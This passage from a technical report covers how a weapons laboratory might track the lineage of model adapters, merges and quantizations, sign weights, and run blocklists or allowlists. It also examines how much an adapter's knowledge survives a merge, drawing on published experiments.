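| A2 | Adapter trained on Restricted Data, on top of B0 | Secret, Restricted Data |
| M1 | B0 + A1 | Unclassified |
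| M2 | B0 + A1 + 0.3·A2 | Secret, Restricted Data |
| Q | M2 quantized | Secret, Restricted Data |
| A3 | Adapter trained on public data, on top of Q | Secret, Restricted Data |
| P | Average of M1 and B0 + A3 | Secret, Restricted Data |

The rule labels five of the eight artifacts as classified, though the developer used classified data directly only once. Q has a different hash and file size from M2, so someone could mistake it for an ordinary compressed version of a public model. A3 is even easier to mistake for a public model, because all its training data is public. A developer who labelled artifacts only by their training data would release it.

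P seems to contain none of A2. Writing out the average gives

P = ½(B0 + A1) + ½(B0 + A3) = B0 + ½·A1 + ½·A3

and A2 does not appear. But the developer trained A3 on top of Q, which includes A2 at a coefficient of 0.3. Training adjusts an adapter to correct the errors of the model underneath it, so a different A2 would have led to a different A3. That meets Denning's definition, under which information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second.

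The effect can be large, as a toy example with one number for each artifact shows. Let B0 = 1, A1 = 0.2 and A2 = 0.5, so M2 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.35, and suppose quantizing leaves this value unchanged. Suppose also that training on the public data always brings the model to 1.5, the value that fits that data best. Then A3 = 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15, and P = 1 + 0.1 + 0.075 = 1.175.

Someone who has P, B0, A1 and the public data, and knows how the developer made P, can calculate the classified number, A2, exactly, even though its coefficient in P is zero. Subtracting B0 and half of A1 from P leaves 0.075, which is half of A3, so A3 is 0.15. The model underneath A3 must have been 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35, of which B0 and A1 account for 1.2. The remaining 0.15 is 0.3·A2, so A2 is 0.5.

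Probably no one could reconstruct A2 from a real P, because very many settings of the weights fit the same public text about equally well and training stops before it reaches any single best value. The toy example shows only that a coefficient of zero does not prove that no information passed, but that is enough to justify classifying P until someone reviews it. A review would probably be more likely to lower P's label than the label of any of the other four classified artifacts.

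The laboratory can also avoid the problem by training a replacement for A3 on top of M1, using the same public data. Adapters take little compute to train, and a P made with the replacement would be unclassified under the rule. This is a good reason to keep a clean branch of every model. Where teams freely mix classified and public artifacts, labels accumulate until almost everything is classified, and people start looking for ways around the rule.

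The second warning sign in P's recipe is that the developer added A3 to B0, although A3 was made for Q. A merging program that compared the base model listed in A3's record with B0 would have stopped the merge, even without any information about classification.

### How well developers keep public records

Hugging Face, the main site for open models, has an optional field for naming a model's base, and it does not verify the entries. The site hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir report that more than 60 per cent of its models have no documented parent, a figure they take from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

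An earlier count, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), covered more than 800,000 models. About 290,000 had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and roughly 180,000 more had cards without useful information about the model they started from. Some of these may have had no parent. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining 330,000 named the actual parent. Many named only the base model at the root of the family. In the eight-artifact example, a card for A3 that named only B0 would be accurate but would leave out Q, M2 and A2.

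Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined two million models on Hugging Face and found that a child model's card was about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, roughly half the length. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a program that picked out the model names in a card's text. The program found the correct base for 54.3 per cent of 2,055 derived models, even though the benchmark included only models whose base was known.

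Automatic records can also fail to identify the parent model. Configuration files on Hugging Face often have a field for the model that training started from, but *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that this field frequently contains a path on the developer's own computer or a temporary directory. The path may have been accurate on the day of training, but nobody else can use it to find the parent. If the software had recorded the parent's hash instead, the entry would still identify the file.

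Aharon and colleagues tested the records of adapters that people might merge. They searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and drew 40 at random from each set of results. An adapter passed if it declared exactly the right base model and changed the weights by more than a minimal amount, meaning that the square root of the sum of the squared changes was above 1. Six of the 80 passed, or 7.5 per cent. Eighteen would not load, and of the 62 that did, 41 declared a different base and 11 made almost no change.

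Many of the adapters that failed would work with the base they declare, such as an earlier version of Mistral, so the 92.5 per cent failure rate is not the share of public adapters that are defective. The 7.5 per cent pass rate is closer to the chance that an adapter found by searching for a given model is meant for that exact model. Similar samples for three other base models gave pass rates of 7.5 to 12.5 per cent.

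One adapter shows why the recorded base matters. Its Hugging Face page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3, an earlier model. The two models' matrices have the same shape, so the merge ran without an error. When Aharon and colleagues added this adapter to a merge of four sound ones, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent. Yet on ten short prompts, its effect on the model's predictions was within the range of the sound adapters, and only the base name in the configuration file revealed the mismatch.

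These rates show which errors ordinary tools allow, but they are not a forecast for classified work, because a weapons laboratory has a duty to keep records and hobbyists on a public site do not. Laboratories and hobbyists use largely the same file formats and merging software, and unless a laboratory changes these tools, they will accept a missing or wrong parent without a warning.

### Formats for storing the record

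Several existing formats could hold part of a lineage record. SLSA provenance, from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes how a build system produced a piece of software. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the components of a product, and both now cover AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's base-model field is the simplest of these formats and the most common among open models.

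| Format | How it identifies parents | How it describes the operation | Classification label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | By hash, in a list of dependencies | Type of build and its settings, which can include merge coefficients | No dedicated field |
| CycloneDX | As ancestors, with optional hashes | Optional description of the workflow | Free text for each dataset |
| SPDX 3.0 | By typed links such as "trained on" and "descendant of", with optional hashes | Type of link, plus a list of training settings | One of four colours for each dataset, from clear to red |
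| Hugging Face base-model field | By repository name | Fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version | None |

SLSA provenance is the closest fit for weights, because it describes one operation at a time and ties the output to its inputs by hash. A developer can treat each training run, merge or quantization as a build. But SLSA does not require a complete list of dependencies, so a record can omit an adapter, which is the error a laboratory needs to prevent. The bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are better at describing datasets. SPDX labels sensitivity with colours from the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, and these cannot express "Secret, Restricted Data". CycloneDX's free text can, though two laboratories might word the same label differently.

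Any of the formats that treat a dataset as an artifact can also capture training on another model's outputs. The developer gives the generated dataset its own record, with the model that produced it as a parent, and lists the dataset as a parent of the new model. Hugging Face's base-model field alone would not capture this connection.

A laboratory could add fields for the label and the approver to SLSA's structure, and sign the record so that nobody can edit it without detection. None of the four formats computes a descendant's label, so the laboratory would have to write a program to do so and rerun it whenever a parent's label changed. If someone discovered that an old public dataset contained a misfiled weapons report, the program would have to follow the links forward from that dataset and relabel every model descended from it, including those already on a public server.

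## What can hashes and signatures prove about a set of weights?

A laboratory can use hashes to identify artifacts in its lineage records and to stop a release by comparing outgoing files with a list. In both uses, a matching hash shows only that two files are bit-for-bit identical, not what the model learned.

### From many files to one signature

A large model is usually a folder of files. The weights fill several of them, and the rest hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. Signing the folder takes four steps:

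1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of every file. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
2. List the file names and their hashes in a fixed order and layout, so that the same folder always gives the same list. This is the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the manifest since.
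4. Save the signature in its own file beside the model.

To verify the model, a program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. In the demonstration, deleting only the configuration file after signing makes verification fail, although the weights are unchanged.

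Hashing each file separately saves time because several programs can hash different files at once. A single program reading one gigabyte a second would need about 33 minutes for a model of a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, developers of extremely large models can also hash portions of a file. They can then compute one root hash for the whole model, which a lineage record can use as the model's identifier. A single signature over the manifest ties the files together, whereas if each file had its own signature, someone could combine correctly signed files from two versions.

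*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for these signatures. An OMS file contains the manifest, the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The format allows notes, but the paper lists training-data sources among the details still to be added. An OMS signature on a merged model would therefore cover its files but would not identify the adapters it contains. The laboratory also has to sign the lineage record, which must include the model's root hash.

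### Signing without a public log

Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, spares developers from guarding a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer or the training program proves its identity through an online login service and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but no changes. A company can watch the log for unauthorised signatures in its name, such as those made by a rogue employee.

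The public log does not suit classified artifacts. Each entry would permanently show who signed and when, and a series of entries from one weapons laboratory would show how often it finishes a model. A computer on an air-gapped network also could not reach the log.

A laboratory still has several options, according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software library that produces OMS signatures. It can run a private Sigstore instance, with its own certificate authority and log, inside the classified network. It can use certificates from an authority its organisation already runs, or generate its own key pair. The library also works with hardware devices that store a private key and sign with it.

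The private instance looks like the best choice for a large laboratory, because security staff can still search the log for unexpected signatures. A private key kept in an ordinary file is the weakest choice, because anyone who copies it can sign as the laboratory without leaving a record in any log.

Users of signed models don't need Sigstore's log either. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to download the company's public certificate and check the signature against it. Users on a classified network could run the same check once someone had carried the certificate in.

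### What a valid signature proves

If two weight files have the same SHA-256 hash, that proves, for practical purposes, that they contain the same bytes. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the best known general attack would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A valid signature on a manifest proves that someone with the private key signed it. It does not prove that the key's owner signed it, or that the owner's description of the model is true.

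The Coalition for Secure AI writes every claim about a model in a form that ends "as attested by identity A". One such claim is that A made model X by process P from inputs I. The signature shows that A made the claim, but what A says about P and I could still be false. The Coalition accepts this, and advises users who catch a signer in a false claim to trust that signer less. That may work for a company that depends on its reputation, but it is a poor remedy for weapons data, because the data could already be on a public site by the time anyone catches the first false claim.

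If an engineer confuses two merged models and signs the classified one with the other's lineage record, the signature will be valid and every later check will succeed. Automatic signing would not prevent this. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle in which the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity. If someone uploaded the wrong adapter to such a site, it would still receive a valid signature.

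What a signature proves also depends on when the model is signed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as the model exists, since an insider could alter or replace the files between the end of training and publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication, which proves what the company published but not that the same files came out of training. Google recommends signing during training and verifying the signature before every use, including when a model becomes the starting point for another training run, but notes that the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

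### Why a small change hides a file from a hash check

SHA-256 is designed so that changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. One more training step, a merge with a coefficient of 0.01 or a conversion to fewer bits therefore produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Adding a note to the file without changing the weights has the same effect.

Hashing each matrix separately can identify some altered copies of a classified model. A matrix keeps its hash if someone renames the file or changes its metadata, as long as the numbers stay in the same format. If someone merges an adapter that covers only half the matrices into a classified model, the hashes of the other half still match the original. The model-signing library, as of version 1.1.1, hashes only files and portions of files, so a laboratory would have to write this check itself. The check would still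 miss a classified adapter merged into a public model, because the matrices the adapter changed have new hashes and the rest match the public model.

The same operation on the same weights can also give different hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantized one model into four formats on two computers with different processors and compilers. Three of the four files differed between the computers, although repeating the job with the same program on the same machine always gave the same file. The differences came from a compiler setting that lets the processor combine a multiplication and an addition and round once instead of twice. Turning the setting off made all four files match, with almost no loss of quality in the one format tested for quality loss.

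A developer might claim to have quantized (compressed) a public model after actually quantizing a classified one. An auditor can quantize the public model again and compare hashes, but a mismatch could mean either that the claim is false or only that the auditor's compiler rounds differently. Recording the software version and compiler settings would remove most of that doubt, though public developers rarely do so. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. None recorded the full build environment, although 19 model cards gave the version of the quantizing software.

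Some quantization methods also run the model on sample text and use the resulting statistics to decide which weights to store most accurately. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text, small numerical differences changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantized file. If the sample text is classified, the labelling rule makes the quantized model classified too, even if its parent is public, so the lineage record should list the sample text as an input.

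### Blocking known files or approving known histories

A blocklist contains the hashes of files that must not be released. In the eight-artifact example, the labelling rule marked five as classified: A2 (the adapter trained on Restricted Data) and its descendants M2, Q, A3 and P. A blocklist containing only A2's hash blocks A2 but not the other four.

The laboratory can do better by adding each descendant's hash to the list as soon as it writes the descendant's record. The list would then cover all five files, but only in their original form. If someone converted Q to another format without recording the conversion, the new file would pass the check.

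An allowlist works the other way round, and releases a model only if its whole signed history leads to approved sources. The check has four steps:

1. Hash the model's files, compare them with the manifest and confirm that an approved signer signed it.
2. Find the model's lineage record, check its signature and read the hashes of the parents.
3. Repeat both steps for each parent until every branch ends at a source that someone has approved, such as a public dataset.
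4. Refuse the release if a record is missing, a signer is unknown or a branch ends anywhere else.

B0, A1 and M1 pass. P fails because its history runs back through A3, Q, M2 and A2 to Restricted Data. An unrecorded copy of Q also fails because it has no history to check. If the Energy Department reviewed and declassified P, the laboratory could add P's hash to the approved sources, and later conversions of P would pass.

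The blocklist is much easier to run. A hash is 32 bytes, so a million of them fit in 32 megabytes, and looking one up takes almost no time once a program has hashed the file. The blocklist also rarely stops a legitimate release, as long as the laboratory leaves out files that a classified model shares with its public base. For example, a fine-tuned model usually keeps the base model's tokenizer unchanged, so listing the tokenizer's hash would block every public model that uses the same one.

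The allowlist adds work at every stage. Each training run, merge and conversion needs a signed record, someone has to decide which sources to approve, and one lost record can stop a release. A developer with years of undocumented checkpoints would have to review them, retrain them or give them up. Outside models are a particular problem because approving one often means accepting an unknown history.

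The Coalition for Secure AI suggests fallbacks for cases where earlier developers did not sign enough, so that users can still verify part of the chain. This is sensible for ordinary software, but at a laboratory that handles weapons data, the unverified part could contain an ancestor trained on classified data, so the laboratory should refuse the release.

A false record can get a model past the allowlist. If A3's record named B0 as its parent instead of Q, P would pass with every signature valid. Generating records automatically reduces this risk, especially if the training program also signs them. Sigstore supports certificates for programs as well as people. But automatic signing does not detect a weapons report misfiled in a dataset approved as public.

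The allowlist is the better rule for deciding on a release because it rejects unknown files by default. A blocklist is still useful where nobody asks for lineage records. For example, a scanner on outgoing email or web uploads could use one to catch an exact copy of A2 that an employee was sending by mistake.

### Holding the blocklist on an unclassified network

Such a scanner needs the blocklist on an unclassified network, where the mistake would happen. Hashes of weights are fairly safe to put there, because nobody can recover millions of weights from 256 bits or find them by guessing. But if a secret document is a known form with one three-digit number filled in, an adversary can hash all thousand versions and see which one matches. The list should therefore contain hashes of weights and not of the documents used to train them.

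The list as a whole reveals more than any one hash. Its length shows roughly how many classified artifacts exist, and comparing dated copies of the list shows when the laboratory made those artifacts. If 40 entries become 90 in a month, an observer can infer a burst of training. Including the full manifests would reveal more, because an observer could guess a model's purpose and size from the names and number of its files. A tokenizer's hash would show which public model the laboratory started from.

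The list could also confirm a leak. Someone who obtained a suspicious adapter could hash it and, if the hash was on the list, know that the adapter was genuine. Cleared staff are not allowed to confirm suspected Restricted Data in open literature, and officials could classify the list itself as a compilation. A laboratory should therefore get a classification decision on the list before moving it, even if each entry is harmless on its own.

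The laboratory could hide how many files it lists each month by adding exactly 100 entries on the first of the month, using random 256-bit values to make up any shortfall. Random values look just like SHA-256 hashes, and the chance that an innocent file matches one is negligible. An observer would learn only that the laboratory had listed at most 100 new files that month. However, a file made on the second of the month would be missing from the list for four weeks. Padding also wouldn't prevent confirmation, since anyone with a copy of a listed file could still hash it and find the match.

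Keeping the list on the classified side avoids both problems. Unclassified staff would send the hash of each file they planned to release to a cleared person, who would answer yes or no. This could work for a few releases a month but not for a scanner that checks thousands of uploads a day. A laboratory could use the classified list for planned releases and, if officials accept the risk of confirmation, give the scanner a padded list of the artifacts that would do the most damage if they escaped.

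### Who signs models, and a draft standard

Model signing became practical for most developers in 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first version of the shared library that April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA had begun signing all the models it publishes in its own catalogue in March, and it still promises this in its current documentation. IBM signs its Granite models through its own Sigstore identity service, but describes the feature as experimental in *Signature verification*. Google describes version 1.0 of the library as stable, although the package page for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, still lists it as alpha software.

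These signatures assure customers that nobody has altered a model since the publisher signed it. They often don't cover the file a customer runs, because other people quantize the model and publish the result. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the quantized file proves who published it but not that it came from the original weights.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard that would cover more of a model's history. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif published the first version in March 2026. According to Liu and Tsai, a second followed on 26 August and is still an individual submission, so no part of the IETF has adopted it. Drafts last at most six months, so this one will lapse in late February 2027 unless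 Sharif revises it or the IETF takes it up.

The March version defines a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment on a server and each answer. Every record contains the hash of the one before it. The developer hashes each training document, then hashes the results together in pairs until one value remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that a given document was in the collection without revealing the others. A weapons laboratory needs proof that no classified report was in the collection. An auditor would have to compare the hashes of all the documents with those of the classified reports, and would find only exact copies.

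The March version also has no record for merging or for adapters. Each record points to a single predecessor, so the format cannot represent a model merged from a base and two adapters. A laboratory could still use the format if it let a record list several predecessors, as SLSA provenance already does.

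## What happens to a small adapter's knowledge when it is merged into a larger model?

Merging makes an adapter's facts much harder to extract by questioning the model. In one published experiment, researchers averaged three adapters, each trained on a different document, and the merged model answered questions about the documents barely better than a model that had never seen them. But the merged weights still contain a scaled-down copy of each adapter's change, and anyone with the public base model can separate these changes from it. A low merge coefficient therefore gives little protection if the public can download the model, though it gives some if they can only question it.

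No public experiment has tested this with classified data. The evidence comes from adapters trained on encyclopedia articles, company accounts, research papers and fictional patient records.

### The arithmetic of merging

Every common method starts from the change that each adapter makes to the base model. For a LoRA, that change is the product given earlier, Δ = (α/r) · B · A. For a fully fine-tuned model, it is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. With a base matrix W, changes Δ₁ to Δ_N and merge coefficients λ₁ to λ_N, the merged matrix is

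W_merged = W + λ₁·Δ₁ + … + λ_N·Δ_N

If every coefficient is 1, the developer is simply adding the adapters together. Task arithmetic, a method from 2022, uses the same formula with other coefficients, often a single value such as 0.5 for every adapter. Averaging N complete models that share a base is also the same formula, with each coefficient equal to 1/N:

(W₁ + … + W_N) / N = W + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N) / N

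TIES, a method from 2023 whose name stands for "trim, elect sign, and merge", deals with adapters that change the same weight in opposite directions:

1. In each adapter, set the smallest changes to zero, for example the smaller half.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign, and add the average to the base weight, with a coefficient if desired.

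DARE (2024) sets a random fraction p of each adapter's changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected total the same. The developer then combines the thinned adapters using one of the other methods.

The table shows how each method changes one weight, which is 1.00 in the base model. A programming adapter changes it by +0.20, a chemistry adapter by −0.30 and an adapter trained on weapons reports by +0.60.

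| Method | Merged weight | Part that comes from the weapons adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Averaging | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| TIES, if all three changes survive trimming | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| DARE with p = 0.5, then averaging, if chance drops only the chemistry change | 1.53 | 0.40 |

TIES discards the chemistry change here because the three changes add up to +0.50. Without the weapons adapter, the other two would add up to −0.10, so TIES would keep the chemistry change, discard the programming one and give a weight of 0.70. The weapons adapter therefore affects which public changes the merged model contains. Subtracting its contribution of 0.30 from the merged weight leaves 1.10, not 0.70.

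A LoRA file stores A and B separately, so some software combines the stored matrices instead of their products. If it adds up the B matrices and the A matrices and divides each sum by √N, the change to the base model is

(ΣBᵢ/√N) · (ΣAⱼ/√N) = (1/N)·ΣBᵢAᵢ + (1/N)·Σ(i≠j) BᵢAⱼ

The first sum on the right is the ordinary average. The second contains products of one adapter's B and another adapter's A, which were never trained together. With four adapters there are twelve such products, and six include a matrix from the weapons adapter.

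A small error in this calculation can change an adapter's strength without any warning. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, report that their code first divided each sum by N instead of √N. With four adapters, each was merged at a sixteenth of its strength instead of a quarter. The program ran normally, and because the scores fell smoothly as the number of adapters rose, the researchers mistook the decline for a natural effect of merging. A lineage record should therefore name the merging software and its version as well as the coefficients, because a listed coefficient of 0.25 may not be the one the software applied.

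### What changes in the file

The rank-16 adapter described earlier, which covers two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, has about 8.4 million weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 0.1 per cent of the total. Merging the adapter into such a model has a much wider effect on the weights, but none on the file size:

- weights that the merge can alter: 2 × 32 × 16,777,216 ≈ 1.07 billion, or 13 per cent of the total
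- file size at two bytes a weight: 16 gigabytes before the merge and 16 gigabytes after it

The merge changes 128 times as many weights as the adapter has, because each entry of B·A combines a row of B with a column of A. It adds no information, since the 8.4 million numbers in the adapter determine all 1.07 billion changes.

Merging more adapters into the same matrices does not increase the number of altered weights or the file size, but it does make the change more complex. The sum of K adapters of rank r has rank at most K·r (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026, *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*), so three rank-16 adapters give a combined change of rank 48 or less.

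Rounding can remove part of a very small change. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02 does not change it. Near 0.001, they are only about 0.000008 apart, so the same addition does change the weight. A merge with a tiny coefficient may therefore alter only some of the 1.07 billion weights.

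If the coefficient is so small that every matrix comes out identical to the base model's, with the same hash, the merged file contains nothing from the adapter. A developer can prove that dilution has removed everything only in this case, and not if even one matrix has changed.

### What an adapter can hold before a merge

Small adapters can store facts with no pattern, such as phone numbers. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on lists of fictional people and their numbers. The lists ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, and the adapters had ranks from 2 to 1,024. Higher-rank adapters stored more, but low-rank adapters stored the most per weight. Recall fell at every rank as the list grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks. Many technical secrets are also single numbers that a reader could not work out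 from the surrounding text, so the phone list is a fairly close public substitute for them.

An adapter can also learn from text included only as background in its training examples. Pulici's team trained some adapters on questions about one Wikipedia article, with the text of a different article included alongside. These adapters recalled more facts than the base model about the included article, but no more about the article the questions covered. They had been trained to predict every word in each example, including the irrelevant article. A developer who trained an adapter on harmless questions with a classified report pasted in as background would likewise be training it on the report.

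### How much a merged model can still answer

The best public measurements come from research on parametric retrieval, which stores documents in adapters instead of putting them in the prompt. *FCPRAG* (2026) describes a method in which a developer trains one adapter for each passage in a collection. When a user asks a question, the system finds the relevant passages and merges their adapters into the model before answering. These researchers want the knowledge to survive the merge, so they report its loss as a failure, but the same loss would partly protect a laboratory worried about leaks.

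Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, tested the approach on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They trained a rank-64 adapter for each document, using questions that a larger model generated from it and answers that Qwen3-8B wrote with the document in view. They then asked new questions without showing the model the document. Across five sets of questions, the model averaged 64.5 with the adapter for the right document, 24.9 without any adapter and 73.6 with the document in the prompt. The gain over 24.9 shows that the adapters had stored content that the base model lacked.

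Most of this gain disappeared when the system averaged several adapters. The table's last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of a single adapter's gain that remained after merging.

| Questions about | No adapter | One retrieved adapter | Several averaged adapters | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (FinQA) | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 (three adapters) | 6% |
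| IT support notes (TechQA) | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 (three adapters) | 7% |
| Long stories and articles (QuALITY) | 43.6 | 70.8 | 44.2 (about five adapters) | 2% |

The single-adapter scores include cases in which the search chose the wrong document. With the right one, the company-accounts score was 49.0.

More of the content survived in another test, which asked multiple-choice questions about fictional patient records of about 11,700 tokens each. The model scored 37.5 without an adapter and 75.3 with the right one. When the search returned five passages, which came from two or three patients on average, the merged model scored 51.2, so it kept a little over a third of the gain. Merging fewer adapters probably explains some of the difference from the company accounts, where the five passages nearly always came from five different documents.

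Rakotonirina's team compared averaging, TIES, DARE and concatenating the adapters' matrices, and the four methods scored within about a point of one another on each of four question sets. Larger adapters did not help either. But Back and colleagues found that the method mattered. TIES worked best in their tests, DARE lost more, and adding adapters at full strength made answer quality collapse because the combined change was several times too large. Scaling it down recovered most of the loss. When they used TIES to merge exactly the adapters that held the needed documents, answer quality was highest with one adapter and fell with each one added, up to five.

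Pulici and colleagues trained 150 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article, and merged between 2 and 32 at a time. To measure stored facts, they asked the model to fill in a blank in a sentence without seeing the article. An article's own adapter raised recall on these sentences by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. In merges of 16 or more, only 12 to 16 per cent of this kind of gain remained, depending on the method. The uncertainty ranges ran from below zero to at most 32 per cent, so large merges may retain none of the gain.

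Traces of the articles were clearer in small merges. Across all merges of 2 to 32 articles, the merged models recalled slightly more than a model with an adapter trained on an unrelated article, and the uncertainty range for this advantage excluded zero for each merge method. Some content can therefore survive averaging, but the advantage was only about 4 to 5 per cent of the recall that an article's own adapter gave.

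Pulici and colleagues point out that the base model had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in its original training. Without an adapter, it reached about 81 per cent of the recall that the special-purpose adapters achieved, so the experiment partly measures how easily a model can retrieve facts it already had. The patient records and company accounts are better substitutes for secrets, because the base model's low scores on them show that it did not know most of the answers.

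These experiments do not directly cover M2, the model in the eight-artifact example that combines a public adapter at full strength with a classified one at 0.3. Averaging three adapters gives each a coefficient of one third, which is close to 0.3, but it also weakens the other two. The full-strength public adapter in M2 would interfere more strongly, which might make the classified facts harder to obtain, but it is the only competing adapter. The share of facts recoverable from M2 could therefore be higher or lower than the 6 or 7 per cent in the tests with three adapters.

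### When the knowledge survives better

Skills that all the adapters share survive a merge much better than facts that only one adapter holds. In the Wikipedia experiment, when the model had the article in its prompt, merges of 16 or more adapters kept 87 to 89 per cent of the advantage that the article's own adapter gave. A single unrelated adapter gave 82 per cent of that advantage, because every adapter had learned to pick answers out of a text.

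The arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that each adapter's change consists of a shared part S and a part Uᵢ that is particular to its document. The average is then

S + (U₁ + … + U_N) / N

The shared part keeps its full size, while each particular part shrinks to 1/N of its size. This is only a possible explanation, because a model's answers do not depend on its weights that simply. But it suggests that a fact repeated across many documents could survive a merge better than one found in a single document.

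Back and colleagues split long stories and articles into chunks, trained an adapter on each chunk and asked questions about the whole text. On Qwen3-8B, the base model answered 26.1 per cent of the QuALITY questions correctly. Adding one retrieved adapter raised this to 39.5 per cent, and merging three raised it to 46.3 per cent. The gain from merging may have come from overlapping content, but three chunks are also more likely than one to include the one with the answer. Either way, the model could still use the adapters' knowledge after they were merged. A laboratory that merged several adapters trained on reports from the same weapons programme should not assume that they would dilute one another.

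Training one adapter on all the documents together keeps much more knowledge than merging separate adapters. In the Wikipedia experiment, a jointly trained adapter kept 94 per cent of the gain in recall for collections of 16 or more articles, compared with 12 to 16 per cent after merging. On the company accounts, joint training scored 13.0 and merging three adapters scored 4.9, but the joint score was still far below the 49.0 of an adapter trained on the right document alone, probably because the joint adapter had to store 380 reports.

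If someone accidentally merged a classified adapter into a public model, users could probably get only a small part of the adapter's content by asking. If a developer left a classified report in the training data for a public adapter, users might get most of what a dedicated adapter would have given them, even though the report was one document among many. Both models inherit the classified label, but the second accident is more urgent.

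### Why a large public base does not hide an addition

An adapter with 0.1 per cent as many weights as the model may seem too small to find. But the base model is public, so it offers no cover. The subtraction shown earlier for one small matrix works for every matrix in a released merge:

released matrix − base matrix = λ₁·Δ₁ + … + λ_N·Δ_N

apart from rounding. Everything the base model learned from trillions of words cancels out, and only the additions remain. If the weapons adapter was the only addition, the difference is that adapter's change multiplied by its coefficient. If the developer also merged public adapters, the difference is a mixture, but the public adapters provide no more secrecy than the public base does, since other people have copies of them too.

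Adapters trained on different material don't cancel one another either. The cosine, the usual measure of whether two changes point the same way, is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Pulici's team compared all 11,175 pairs of their 150 adapters and found an average cosine of 0.0066, with none below 0.004 or above 0.013. Averaging 16 such adapters of equal size shrinks each one to a sixteenth of its size, but the combined change is still about a quarter as large as one original adapter. Each adapter supplies about a sixteenth of the combined change, measured by squared size, which is small but not negligible.

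Kawamoto and colleagues could still detect known adapters in a sum of several adapters. They tested image classifiers and combined adapters trained for different base models, so the result may not carry over to language models. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions in a merge of language models from the weights alone, using the fact that separate fine-tuning runs produce nearly unrelated changes.

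The difference between a release's weights and its base model's is only a set of numbers, and someone who computed it might learn little or nothing, especially if the adapter had stored its facts poorly. But the argument that a small adapter is lost in a large model fails, so a laboratory should not treat the adapter's small share of the weights as evidence that a release is safe.

Merging hides an adapter's changes better when a company starts from its own unreleased model, because outsiders can't subtract a base model they don't have. If the company trains the merged model further, the difference between that model and its base also includes the effects of the later training. Neither step removes what the model learned from the classified data, and the company's own staff, or an intruder with access to its storage, would have the unreleased base.

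When a model is available only through a website or an online service, outsiders don't have its weights, so the risk depends on its answers. In that case, the experiments on merged adapters give some reassurance, although the experimenters asked ordinary questions and did not try to extract as much as possible from a weakened adapter. That reassurance no longer holds if the company later publishes the weights.

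### Taking an adapter back out

When a developer discovers a classified adapter in a merge, the safest repair is to repeat the merge without it, using the remaining files and coefficients in the lineage record. This requires the laboratory to have kept the parent models and the exact settings.

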